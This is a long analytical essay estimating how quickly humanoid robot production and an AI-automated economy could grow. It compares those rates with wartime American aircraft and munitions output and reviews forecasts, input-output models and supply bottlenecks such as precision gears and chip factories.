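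Todd's starting figure of 10,000 is out of date. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reports that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, gives the firm's later figures of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. The third-quarter pace is about 64,000 a year, which is 13.9 doublings short of a billion.

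| Assumed pace | Doubling time | From 10,000 a year | From 64,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime aircraft | 10 months | 13.8 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as fast | 5 months | 6.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 months | 5.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Five times wartime aircraft | 2 months | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Ten times wartime aircraft | 1 month | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

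Other counts of current output differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report with more than twice as many. That gap equals only about ten months of growth at the wartime pace.

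Ordinary commercial growth is already about as fast as the growth of aircraft production during the war. Third-quarter shipments were 45 per cent above the average for the first two quarters. The midpoints of those periods are four and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about eight months. The industry has also grown faster than some recent forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for the whole year, a figure that Chinese makers had almost certainly passed by September.

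Forecasters still expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts that humanoid shipments will grow by nearly 95 per cent a year, doubling every twelve months or slightly longer, to more than 510,000 in 2030. If that rate continued after 2030, output would reach a billion a year around 2041.

### What today's robots can do

Todd's estimate applies to robots that can truly replace people in physical jobs, and most of the robots now being shipped cannot. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. If those shares held in the third quarter, robot makers were shipping only about 11,500 robots a year for industrial work. That is close to Todd's original 10,000 and raises the number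 of doublings needed to reach a billion back to 16.4.

The founder of the robot maker UBTech says that even the robots in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the industry must next show that its robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making them in such numbers.

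How much this delays a build-up depends on whether the weakness is in software or hardware. The commenter who predicted a billion robots within a year thought it was mostly software. He thought a robot that needed plugging in often, worked slowly and wore out after a year would still be adequate for factories and building sites if the AI controlling it were good enough. If he is right, better AI could make today's designs useful almost at once, and the count could start from 64,000 or more. If hands and joints also need redesigning, manufacturers would first have to develop new models. Developing a new model took two to four years for most American aircraft in the war.

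### Why the first doublings can come quickly

A constant doubling time is misleading when a product made in small numbers starts to take over factories from a much larger industry. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly those factories can switch to making robots, and very little on how many robots were made the year before.

If Todd is right that the world's car factories could make 840 million robots a year, and manufacturers need two years to convert the first tenth of those factories, output would rise from 64,000 to 84 million robots a year over that period. That is more than ten doublings, or one about every ten weeks. Converting the remaining factories would add only another 3.3 doublings, because output can grow at most tenfold once a tenth of the capacity is in use. Any further growth would need new factories.

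The ten-month doubling time for aircraft includes little of this early jump, because the United States already had an aircraft industry in 1939. Synthetic rubber is a better guide to a product that starts from almost nothing, and its output doubled about every five and a half months between 1941 and 1944. A forecaster might use the rubber rate for the first ten doublings or so, then the aircraft rate for the rest:

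(10.4 × 5.5 months) + (3.3 × 10 months) ≈ 90 months

On this mixed assumption, robot output would reach 840 million a year in about seven and a half years without help from AI. That is closer to Todd's five years than the estimate from the aircraft rate alone. The assumption is also generous, since it requires the same rate to last for more than ten doublings, while rubber output went through between six and seven before growth slowed.

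A small test of car-plant conversion may already be under way. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, a page of industry news, reports that Tesla is converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robot. How long Tesla takes to reach its planned production rate there, and how much of the old equipment it can keep, would be much better evidence than an assumed 50 per cent.

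### Why weight is a poor measure of capacity

Todd's method implies that a converted factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. But weight mainly measures how much material passes through a factory, not which machines are needed to shape it. Much of a car's weight is in large steel panels and castings, while a robot has more of its weight in motors, gears and sensors, and a press that stamps car doors cannot cut gears. Ford had the same problem in 1940, when its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what its aircraft-engine plant needed.

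Several people discussing Todd's post argued that a robot has more motors and joints than a whole car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. Todd agreed that he should have halved his estimate to allow for this. The commenter who expected very fast growth replied that the difference was small, because electric cars and robots both use batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and neither needs exotic materials or a clean room.

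Wartime production provides a rough check. American factories built more than 3 million cars in 1941, weighing about 3,000 pounds each, or at least 9 billion pounds in total. In 1944, after the largest expansion in its history, the American aircraft industry produced about 96,000 aircraft averaging 11,500 pounds, or 1.1 billion pounds in total, about 12 per cent of the weight of the cars. If the weight of car factories' output fell by the same proportion when they switched to making robots, they would make about 200 million robots a year instead of the estimated 840 million.

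The comparison is rough and could err in either direction. Car makers also built tanks, lorries and guns, so aircraft were only part of their output, but most of the airframes came from factories that had never made cars. Still, the comparison suggests that 50 per cent is optimistic for a complicated product.

Capacity can also be measured in money. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had revenue of about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 robots. That is at most $31,000 per robot. At that price, the $2 trillion a year that Shulman gives for the car industry would buy about 65 million robots, well short of a billion.

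Prices would fall as output grew. Todd assumes that costs drop by 20 per cent with each doubling, but notes that estimates for different industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. After 13.9 doublings at 20 per cent, a $31,000 robot would cost about $1,400, and a billion of them would cost less than the world now spends on cars. At 5 per cent, the same robot would cost about $15,000, and a billion would cost more than seven times the car industry's revenue. The lower rate is closer to what Lafond and colleagues found for the full cost of American military products, although those costs also fell over time.

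### Suppliers, batteries and repairs

A commenter on Todd's post objects more broadly that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Large car plants depend on layers of suppliers spread across whole regions, and one missing component can stop the line. The commenter adds that machines with many precise joints, such as surgical robots, are still largely made by hand, and expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take twenty years.

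The twenty-year figure now looks too pessimistic, since AgiBot alone had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. The point about suppliers is stronger. AgiBot told Global Times that setting up supply chains, quality control and a steady pace of production were "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype. American shipyards had the same trouble with components in the winter of 1942–43.

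Batteries could also run short. Todd passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, but that is probably too high. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would last nearly seven hours. A billion such batteries would hold as much energy as those of about 30 million electric cars. Battery makers would have to expand a great deal, but far less than tenfold unless each robot carried several batteries or a much larger one.

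Another reader thought Todd had underestimated the cost of repairs. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years and that its annual maintenance costs a third of its purchase price. A car driven for twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times as far as the average American car. If maintenance rose in proportion to distance, Todd's figure of 10 per cent of a car's price each year would become 220 per cent. At that rate, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.50 an hour, still far below a factory wage in a rich country.

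The greater difficulty for a rapid build-up is that repairs use the same scarce parts and skilled labour as new robots. Wear also limits how many robots a given rate of production can keep in use. Producing a billion robots a year would eventually sustain three billion at work if each lasted three years, but only one billion if each lasted one year.

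## Comparing the wartime rate with models of an automated economy

Robots and machine tools can help to build more robots and machine tools, so each year's output can raise the next year's capacity. The 6,791 bombers that Ford completed at Willow Run did not add to capacity in this way.

Suppose a group of factories with 1,000 robots can make 500 robots a year, along with the buildings and power supply those robots need. If the new robots go to the army, output will still be 500 a year a decade later. If they go to work in new factories, output will grow by half each year and pass 19,000 in the tenth year.

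Wartime production also compounded to some extent, since machine tools made more machine tools, but factories could not make workers. Binder argues that the limited supply of workers is the main reason growth is slow today. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out, because extra machines would have nobody to run them. If robots could do all the work, their owners could put far more of the output into expansion.

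### Two estimates of the first doubling

In a Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number once AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. They expect a one-off gain from AI-directed human labour to come first. They use two methods, both of which assume today's physical technology.

Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion. If all of that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years:

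$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robot labour, and that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

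Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, mostly because of the cost of factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, since its owner can spread the cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and the charge would be roughly ten times as high. They then halve the estimate, because perhaps half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do instead. The result is again about a year or less.

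Both methods are imprecise. Manufacturers rely on mines and power stations, which need far more capital per dollar of output than most factories. The payback method values a robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots became common. The note puts the first doubling at around a year in one place and at "a few years" in another.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. They estimate that the cost of a robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and that each halving would double the growth rate. If each halving took three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the number of robots could double nine times in a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate.

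The wartime evidence suggests slower learning. Lafond and colleagues found that the costs of 523 military products fell by only about 4 per cent with each doubling of experience. At that rate, costs take 17 doublings to halve. But costs fell with time as well as with experience. One reader of Forethought's note also argues that superintelligent engineers would learn more than people do from each doubling.

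### How input-output tables give a growth rate

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces these rough ratios with government records of what each American industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such input-output tables in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a few percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize again.

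A table of this kind records, for example, how much electricity and ore a smelter uses for each dollar of aluminium. It can be combined with data on the buildings and machines each industry owns to show how quickly the industries together could reproduce themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate.

An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other makes energy, robots do all the work, and nobody consumes anything.

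| | Machinery | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Output a year | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Energy used a year | $20 billion | none |
| Machines installed | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The machinery industry uses all the energy. The two industries have $200 billion of machines between them, and if a tenth wear out each year, $20 billion of the new machines must replace them. The other $80 billion can expand both industries:

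growth rate = ($100 billion − $20 billion) ÷ $200 billion = 0.40 a year

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.7 years

In the formula, 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that new machines start work at once. If both industries ran twice as many hours, they would need half as many machines for the same output, so growth would rise to 0.90 a year and the doubling time would fall to about nine months. If $40 billion of the new machines were cars and refrigerators for households, growth at the original hours would fall to 0.20 a year.

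The full calculation uses the same balance for 398 industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's output. A gives the materials and services used up for each dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital each industry needs. The calculation finds the highest growth rate g at which every industry gets the inputs it needs, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

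### How fast an automated economy could double

The American tables give a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year with today's production methods, free labour and current working hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds the costs and delays of a real economy one at a time. The round-the-clock column still allows for maintenance and other normal stoppages.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate, current hours | Doubling time | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time |
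|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus building delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption of about half the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy doubles every 14 months, close to the pace of American munitions output between 1941 and 1944. The model therefore implies that a whole economy could grow about as fast as the sector that wartime America prioritised over all others.

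Robots make little difference to the result. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, they make up only 1.4 per cent of output, while machinery's share rises from 1.1 to 17 per cent. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time with round-the-clock operation rises from 0.9 years to 1.5, before accounting for mining costs and delays. The energy source matters about as much, since an economy running entirely on solar power and batteries would also take about 1.5 years to double on the same basis.

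The result doesn't depend heavily on American data either. With free labour and current hours, tables for 15 other rich countries give doubling times of about 1 to 1.8 years, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable.

Building delays have a limited effect because each unit of capital sits idle, on average, for only about half the time a factory takes to build. The 14-month figure assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double every 18 months, excluding mining costs. But American aircraft plants needed 13 months after their first delivery to reach full production, so the wait for useful equipment could be longer than any wait used in the model.

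### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine builders for such growth. Binder models the change in the mix of industries with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand, and households keep consuming as much as they do now.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Energy takes the longest of the main industries to double because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the size of the economy because every other industry needs it.

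With factories running round the clock and no building delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. Realistic delays lengthen that to about four years, and the second doubling takes about two more. If the economy reinvests only half its output and new capital takes six months to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If it reinvests only 30 per cent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

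| Output | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American aircraft, by weight, 1939–44 | 10 months |
| American munitions, 1941–44 | 13 months |
| Automated economy, best mix of industries | 14 months |
| The same economy, with about half its output consumed | 26 months |
| Energy, starting from today's economy, first doubling | about 4 years |
| Energy, second doubling | about 2 years |
| American GDP, 1939–44 | 5.3 years |

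The first doubling of energy output is only a little faster than the growth of the whole American economy in the war. American steel output, which other industries also depended on, almost doubled in the five years from 1939. So an automated economy might grow at close to the wartime rate for the first few years, and much faster only after that.

### Why converting factories barely helps in the model

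Binder also tests how much time the planner could save by taking apart existing buildings and machines and using the components elsewhere. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of buildings and machines. Even if nearly all of this were recoverable, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

This seems to contradict the wartime record. American car makers moved most of their machine tools to war work within months, and Soviet factories tripled munitions output almost entirely by taking resources from other uses.

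Much of the contradiction disappears when growth in one product is separated from growth in the whole economy. Motor vehicles make up 1.8 per cent of American output, and machinery 1.1 per cent. If every car plant could switch to machinery without losing any capacity, machinery output would rise to 2.6 times its current level, but total output would stay the same and the economy would have no more power stations. Converting the plants would speed up machinery production, which already doubles within months in the model, but would do little for energy, which takes years.

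The same was true in the war, when American aircraft output soared but GDP did not quite double.

The model also requires household consumption to stay at its present level, so the planner can't cut it as wartime governments did. That rules out ending car production for private buyers and anything like the Soviet policy of halving total consumption. Most existing capital is used to meet household needs. Much of the other capital that a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, which can't be used to make steel.

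Letting households put off buying durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, has a negligible effect because these goods make up less than 2 per cent of consumption in the model. Deeper cuts to consumption would release more workers, energy and building capacity, but Binder does not test them. His finding is therefore strong evidence that converting factories would not quickly double a peacetime economy, but weak evidence about what a government willing to impose wartime hardship could achieve.

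The doubling time of energy output is also a poor guide to how fast robot output could grow. Todd's estimate that car factories could make about a billion robots a year could be right even if energy output took four years to double. Binder's own model has about 20 million robots after four years because the growing economy in it builds only as many as it needs.

### Faster methods

All these results assume that robots use the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers and their wages. Binder expects considerably faster growth if the methods change. An automated mine needs no offices or canteen, and its trucks need no cabs. An economy that doubles every year also has little need for machines that last thirty years, so it could use cheaper ones that wear out sooner.

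Some of the faster production methods are older ones. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per unit of output, so with free labour it could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's industry. Binder estimates that these changes combined would allow a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

That would be faster than wartime aircraft production, but the evidence is weaker than for the 14-month figure. Binder's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be came from an AI model, with no measurements to support them. Changing methods across the economy would also take time. Field found that American manufacturing became less productive when wartime factories had to learn quickly how to make new products, and the calculation leaves out any such loss.

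In a later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers what better technology could do for energy. A power system can't reproduce itself faster than it generates the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and generates 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Today's large silicon solar plants have an energy payback time of about a year.

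Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder and an AI model designed a much thinner system to last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. The system could double roughly every 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build. It depends on some parts that nobody yet makes on a large scale, including a new type of solar cell.

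Such a system would remove only the energy limit on growth. In Binder's model of current technology, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He also accepts that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and that their production might be harder to speed up than energy production.

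### How many robots suppliers could support

The input-output tables treat robots as an average of existing products such as machinery and electronics. Denain and Rivière (2026) instead examine the parts that robots are made of in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They assume that people run the factories, without robots building robots or superintelligent AI directing the work.

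In one scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The first estimate of how fast production could then grow is based on sudden rises in demand, most of them in the Second World War. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoids gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

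Their count of parts gives a lower figure. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40. Factories make about 3 million a year of one type. Each robot needs six of that type, so current supply would support only 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year.

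That range is what the supply of reducers might allow. Their overall judgement is more cautious, partly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 9 to 12 months |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 6 to 8 months |
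| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Under 6 months |

The cautious range is very close to the ten-month doubling time of wartime aircraft. Denain and Rivière base this range mainly on parts and factory construction, so it is fairly good support for using the wartime rate as a first estimate for humanoids.

Denain and Rivière also estimate that a humanoid factory can produce about 0.09 robots a year for each square foot of floor, compared with 0.1 vehicles in a car factory. That is much closer to the assumption in *AI 2027* that a car plant could make one robot for each car than to Todd's figure of nine. But the robot estimate comes from one American factory's target, which they reduced by 40 per cent, and that factory has not yet come close to it.

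### The chip-factory bottleneck

Every robot also needs computing power, and advanced chip factories are among the slowest factories to build. An engineer at a Samsung chip plant argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI would speed up chip manufacturing very little. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow by 17 or 18 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 per cent. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four.

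A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, and the machines that print the finest circuits take seven to nine months to assemble and install. A silicon wafer then goes through thousands of steps, which can take months. Engineers have to make batch after batch, finding faults and adjusting the process, before enough of the chips work. AI could analyse each batch faster but would still have to wait for the next one. Robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these plants except repairs.

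The engineer calls the size of the speed-up a guess. The starting figure of 14 per cent is also a forecast of commercial growth, which can be well below what an industry could achieve with unlimited money and first claim on every supplier. But demand for chips is already very strong. Stratechery reports that the head of the chip maker TSMC asked about power shortages at data centres and was told that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

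*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip production over the next decade, but that a large expansion is still plausible. AI could relieve that shortage directly, but it would have more trouble reducing the delays the Samsung engineer describes.

How much any of this would slow an industrial build-up depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate that one server with eight chips could supply the computing for about 130 workers. The 200,000 chips that xAI installed in Memphis would then be enough for more than 3 million workers, and existing chips could support the first few doublings. But the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would support only about 30,000 workers.

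Data centres make up 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy Binder models, but a shortage of a product that makes up a small share of output can stop production. A shortage of valves held up American ships in the winter of 1942–43, although valves must have been only a small part of a ship's cost. Input-output tables group thousands of products into each industry, so they can easily hide a shortage of one specialised machine.

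### The assumption of full automation

The greatest uncertainty is whether robots and AI will be able to do all the work that industrial growth requires. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes they will be and calculates what would follow. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

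Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will sharply accelerate science and technology, but that economic growth will be orders of magnitude below the explosive forecasts. No economy has come near the rates in Binder's model. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* cites South Korea as an example of fast growth. Its stock of physical capital grew by about 13 per cent a year, doubling every five and a half years, compared with every 14 months in the model. But South Korea still needed people to run its machines, so its record can't establish what would happen without that limit.

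Automation could also fall slightly short of complete. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move from the other nineteen to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If production doubled every 14 months, that would take about five years. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, which would take less than three years.

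The reply works best if almost anyone can do the remaining tasks. When American aircraft plants hired large numbers of inexperienced people in 1942, output per worker stopped rising for months. If the remaining tasks needed rare skills, such as repairing chip-making machines, skilled workers would run short long before production had grown 20-fold.

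## Adjusting the wartime rate for direction by AI

American aircraft output doubled about every ten months during the war. If AI systems ran a similar build-up today, some differences from the wartime effort would raise output once, and others would change how fast it kept growing. Doubling the output of every existing factory once would save ten months at the wartime rate. Cutting the doubling time from ten months to five would save five months on every doubling, or almost three years over a hundredfold increase.

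### Planning and tracking suppliers

Forethought suggests that AI systems could coordinate large numbers of people by tracking what each one is doing and continually adjusting the plan. A 1940s planner with perfect information might have shortened the doubling time for aircraft by about a fifth. That reduction would apply to every doubling, because each one creates new shortages to manage.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff's work suggests a smaller gain, since they found that central allocation of metals did little for American output. Manufacturers also now track orders and stocks by computer, so they probably waste less than the shipyards of 1942 did. But AI engineers could shorten work that wartime planners had to wait for, such as designing special tools. A gain of a fifth is a reasonable guess for better allocation and faster engineering together.

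### The tenfold gain from directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI direction to multiply physical output about tenfold before robots do most of the work, and Forethought thinks this could happen within a few years. Manual workers would carry phones or wear cameras and microphones. AI systems would advise each of them in real time and use the recordings to improve whole factories.

The estimate multiplies three factors. The first is about 2 for higher worker productivity, because the very best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. The second is about 3 for better-run organisations, because firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. The third is 2 for a larger manual workforce, as AI takes over office work and the people who did it move to physical jobs. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round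 down to 10.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI advice helps manual workers. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that most studies of AI assistance concern desk jobs, though research on factory workers fixing production-line faults is an exception. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a headset system that tracks what people do in a cleanroom and guides them through each step. It shows that such guidance is technically possible, but not that it doubles a factory's output.

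The best measurements come from customer support. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that live AI help raised productivity there by 15 per cent, and by up to 30 per cent for less experienced staff. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports gains of 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices, and argues that the gain depends on how the employer fits AI into the work. These studies tested far weaker AI than Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, so the eventual gain could be larger. But the best manual workers outperform average ones partly because they have more stamina and practised manual skill, which advice can't supply.

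Novices gain the most from guidance, so it would be more valuable in a mobilization than in an ordinary year. Output per worker stalled in American aircraft plants when they took on many inexperienced workers in 1942, and good instructions for every recruit might have prevented much of that stall.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a much lower estimate of the gain from running organisations better. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. About a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could most plausibly improve. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. Closing a third of the gap would raise an average plant's output by 12 to 15 per cent. AI managers might do better than any human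 manager has, so the plants they run could outperform even today's best.

The factor for extra manual workers matters for the whole economy, but the wartime growth in aircraft output already includes the effect of heavy recruitment from other industries.

| Source of the gain | Forethought's factor | Factor to add to the wartime rate for one product |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.15 to 1.34 |
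| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.12 to 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1, because the rate already includes recruitment |
| Combined | 12, rounded to 10 | 1.3 to 2 |

A 1.3- to 2-fold gain would save four to ten months at the wartime rate, while a tenfold gain would save 33 months. Both estimates assume that the supply of parts and materials keeps up, because workers who assemble twice as many robots also use twice as many gears.

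### Working round the clock

Robots can work through the night, which Forethought treats as tripling the hours of a human worker. The wartime rate already includes much of this gain because, according to Smithsonian Magazine, American aircraft and engine plants ran 24 hours a day after Pearl Harbor.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with free labour, an automated economy could grow at a maximum rate of 0.85 a year if plants ran as they would in a wartime emergency, stopping only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The maximum would be 1.38 a year if no machine ever stopped. The ratio suggests that machines already working wartime hours could produce at most about 1.6 times as much. Binder expects robots to achieve only part of that gain, because cutting tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool.

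### Learning more from each unit, and better designs

Suppose AI engineers learned ten times as much as people do from each robot they made. If the learning curve kept its shape, their factory would be as efficient as a human-run factory that had made ten times as many robots, or 3.3 more doublings. If each doubling cut labour per robot by 20 per cent, the AI-run factory would need about half as much labour per robot as a human-run factory that had made the same number. If each doubling cut total cost per robot by only 4 per cent, as Lafond and colleagues found for military products in general, its robots would cost 13 per cent less. In both cases the factory would get a one-time gain and then improve at the usual rate per doubling.

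A steeper learning curve would have a lasting effect. If each doubling of cumulative output cut labour per unit by 28 per cent, as at Boeing's B-17 plant, instead of 20 per cent, a workforce that doubled every year would double its output every 6.3 months instead of every 8.1, also a reduction of about a fifth.

Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth. Engineers who understand the physics can sometimes build on the first attempt what earlier builders reached by trial and error, and AI might make this possible for many more products. But some of the productivity gains attributed to learning in wartime factories came from new machinery, and factories directed by AI would still have to wait for such machinery.

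Better designs could also relieve a shortage of parts. Denain and Rivière base their estimates on a fairly simple humanoid. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if enough manufacturers copied hands that complex, each robot could need at least three times as many precision gears. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has used better software to do precise tasks with simple grippers. If AI could do the same work with simple hands, manufacturers could make about three times as many robots from the same supply of gears, or about one and a half doublings.

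Redesigning the factories would bring further gains, but these would take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy could double in about nine and a half months if it left out offices and everything else that only human workers need. Better management, cheaper short-lived machines and more labour-intensive methods would reduce that to about six months. Binder is most confident about the gain from leaving out what only human workers need. New methods also carry a risk, as shown by the attempt at the army's Mesquite shell plant to adapt equipment designed for a different shell.

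### Less slack, and suppliers in rival countries

Today's factories have some spare capacity, though an AI-directed build-up could not draw on as many unemployed workers as there were in 1940. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum growth rate would rise from 0.61 to 0.77 a year if machines never stood idle during existing shifts. This suggests that factories could produce very roughly a quarter more without working longer hours. AI might also free up workers by taking over office jobs.

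The Soviet Union had very little slack in 1941, yet its munitions output doubled every 14 to 16 months between 1940 and 1942. American munitions output doubled every 13 months between 1941 and 1944. The two economies differed too much for a precise comparison, but a rough one suggests that a lack of slack lengthens the doubling time by perhaps a tenth or a fifth.

Losing foreign suppliers could cause a much longer delay. Denain and Rivière describe Chinese manufacturing clusters where robot makers and their suppliers work close together, which lets them improve parts far faster than their more scattered Japanese competitors. American manufacturers took about two years to replace the natural rubber they lost in 1942. Losing access to a critical Chinese robot part could similarly add a year or two to a rival country's lead time, less whatever time it saved by stockpiling or buying from allies.

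### Harder products, regulation and slow equipment

Robots are probably no harder to make than wartime bombers. Denain and Rivière note that makers of precision gears work to micrometre precision, while chip makers work to nanometres, and that gear production needs no clean rooms. They also think companies could train most of the factory staff during the year or so it takes to build a plant. Difficulty is therefore a weak reason to lengthen the wartime doubling time for humanoids, but a strong one for advanced chips, since the Samsung engineer expects capacity to take more than four years to double even with AI.

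Regulation can delay a factory or block it. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that an automated economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His model supports this claim where regulation only delays factories. If new buildings took two years to become useful instead of six months, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.68 to 0.49 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 12 months to 17.

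Bans and safety rules could limit production, because a factory can't expand for long if nobody is allowed to buy its product, but their effect is harder to quantify. Todd expects institutions to demand better-than-human performance from robots in some jobs, as they do from driverless cars, and he thinks a massive backlash could keep robots out of many uses.

Long waiting lists can make equipment seem slower to build than it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a manufacturer needs about three months to build a large power transformer and a year to build a ship's hull, although customers wait years for either. A programme with top priority could have its orders filled first, but only by delaying other buyers. Manufacturers would have to expand too to shorten the wait for everyone.

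Delays also reduce the benefit of AI's other improvements. Binder uses a simple model in which output becomes new machines that start work after a delay of L years. If the machines would multiply at a rate a without the delay, their actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a delay of six months, doubling the machines' productivity (raising a from 1 to 2) increases growth from 0.70 to 1.13 a year, or by 61 per cent. Doubling it with a delay of two years increases growth from 0.43 to 0.60 a year, or by 41 per cent. An AI planner would therefore gain a lot from shortening the slowest deliveries, even if it had already made the factories very efficient.

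### Who has the authority

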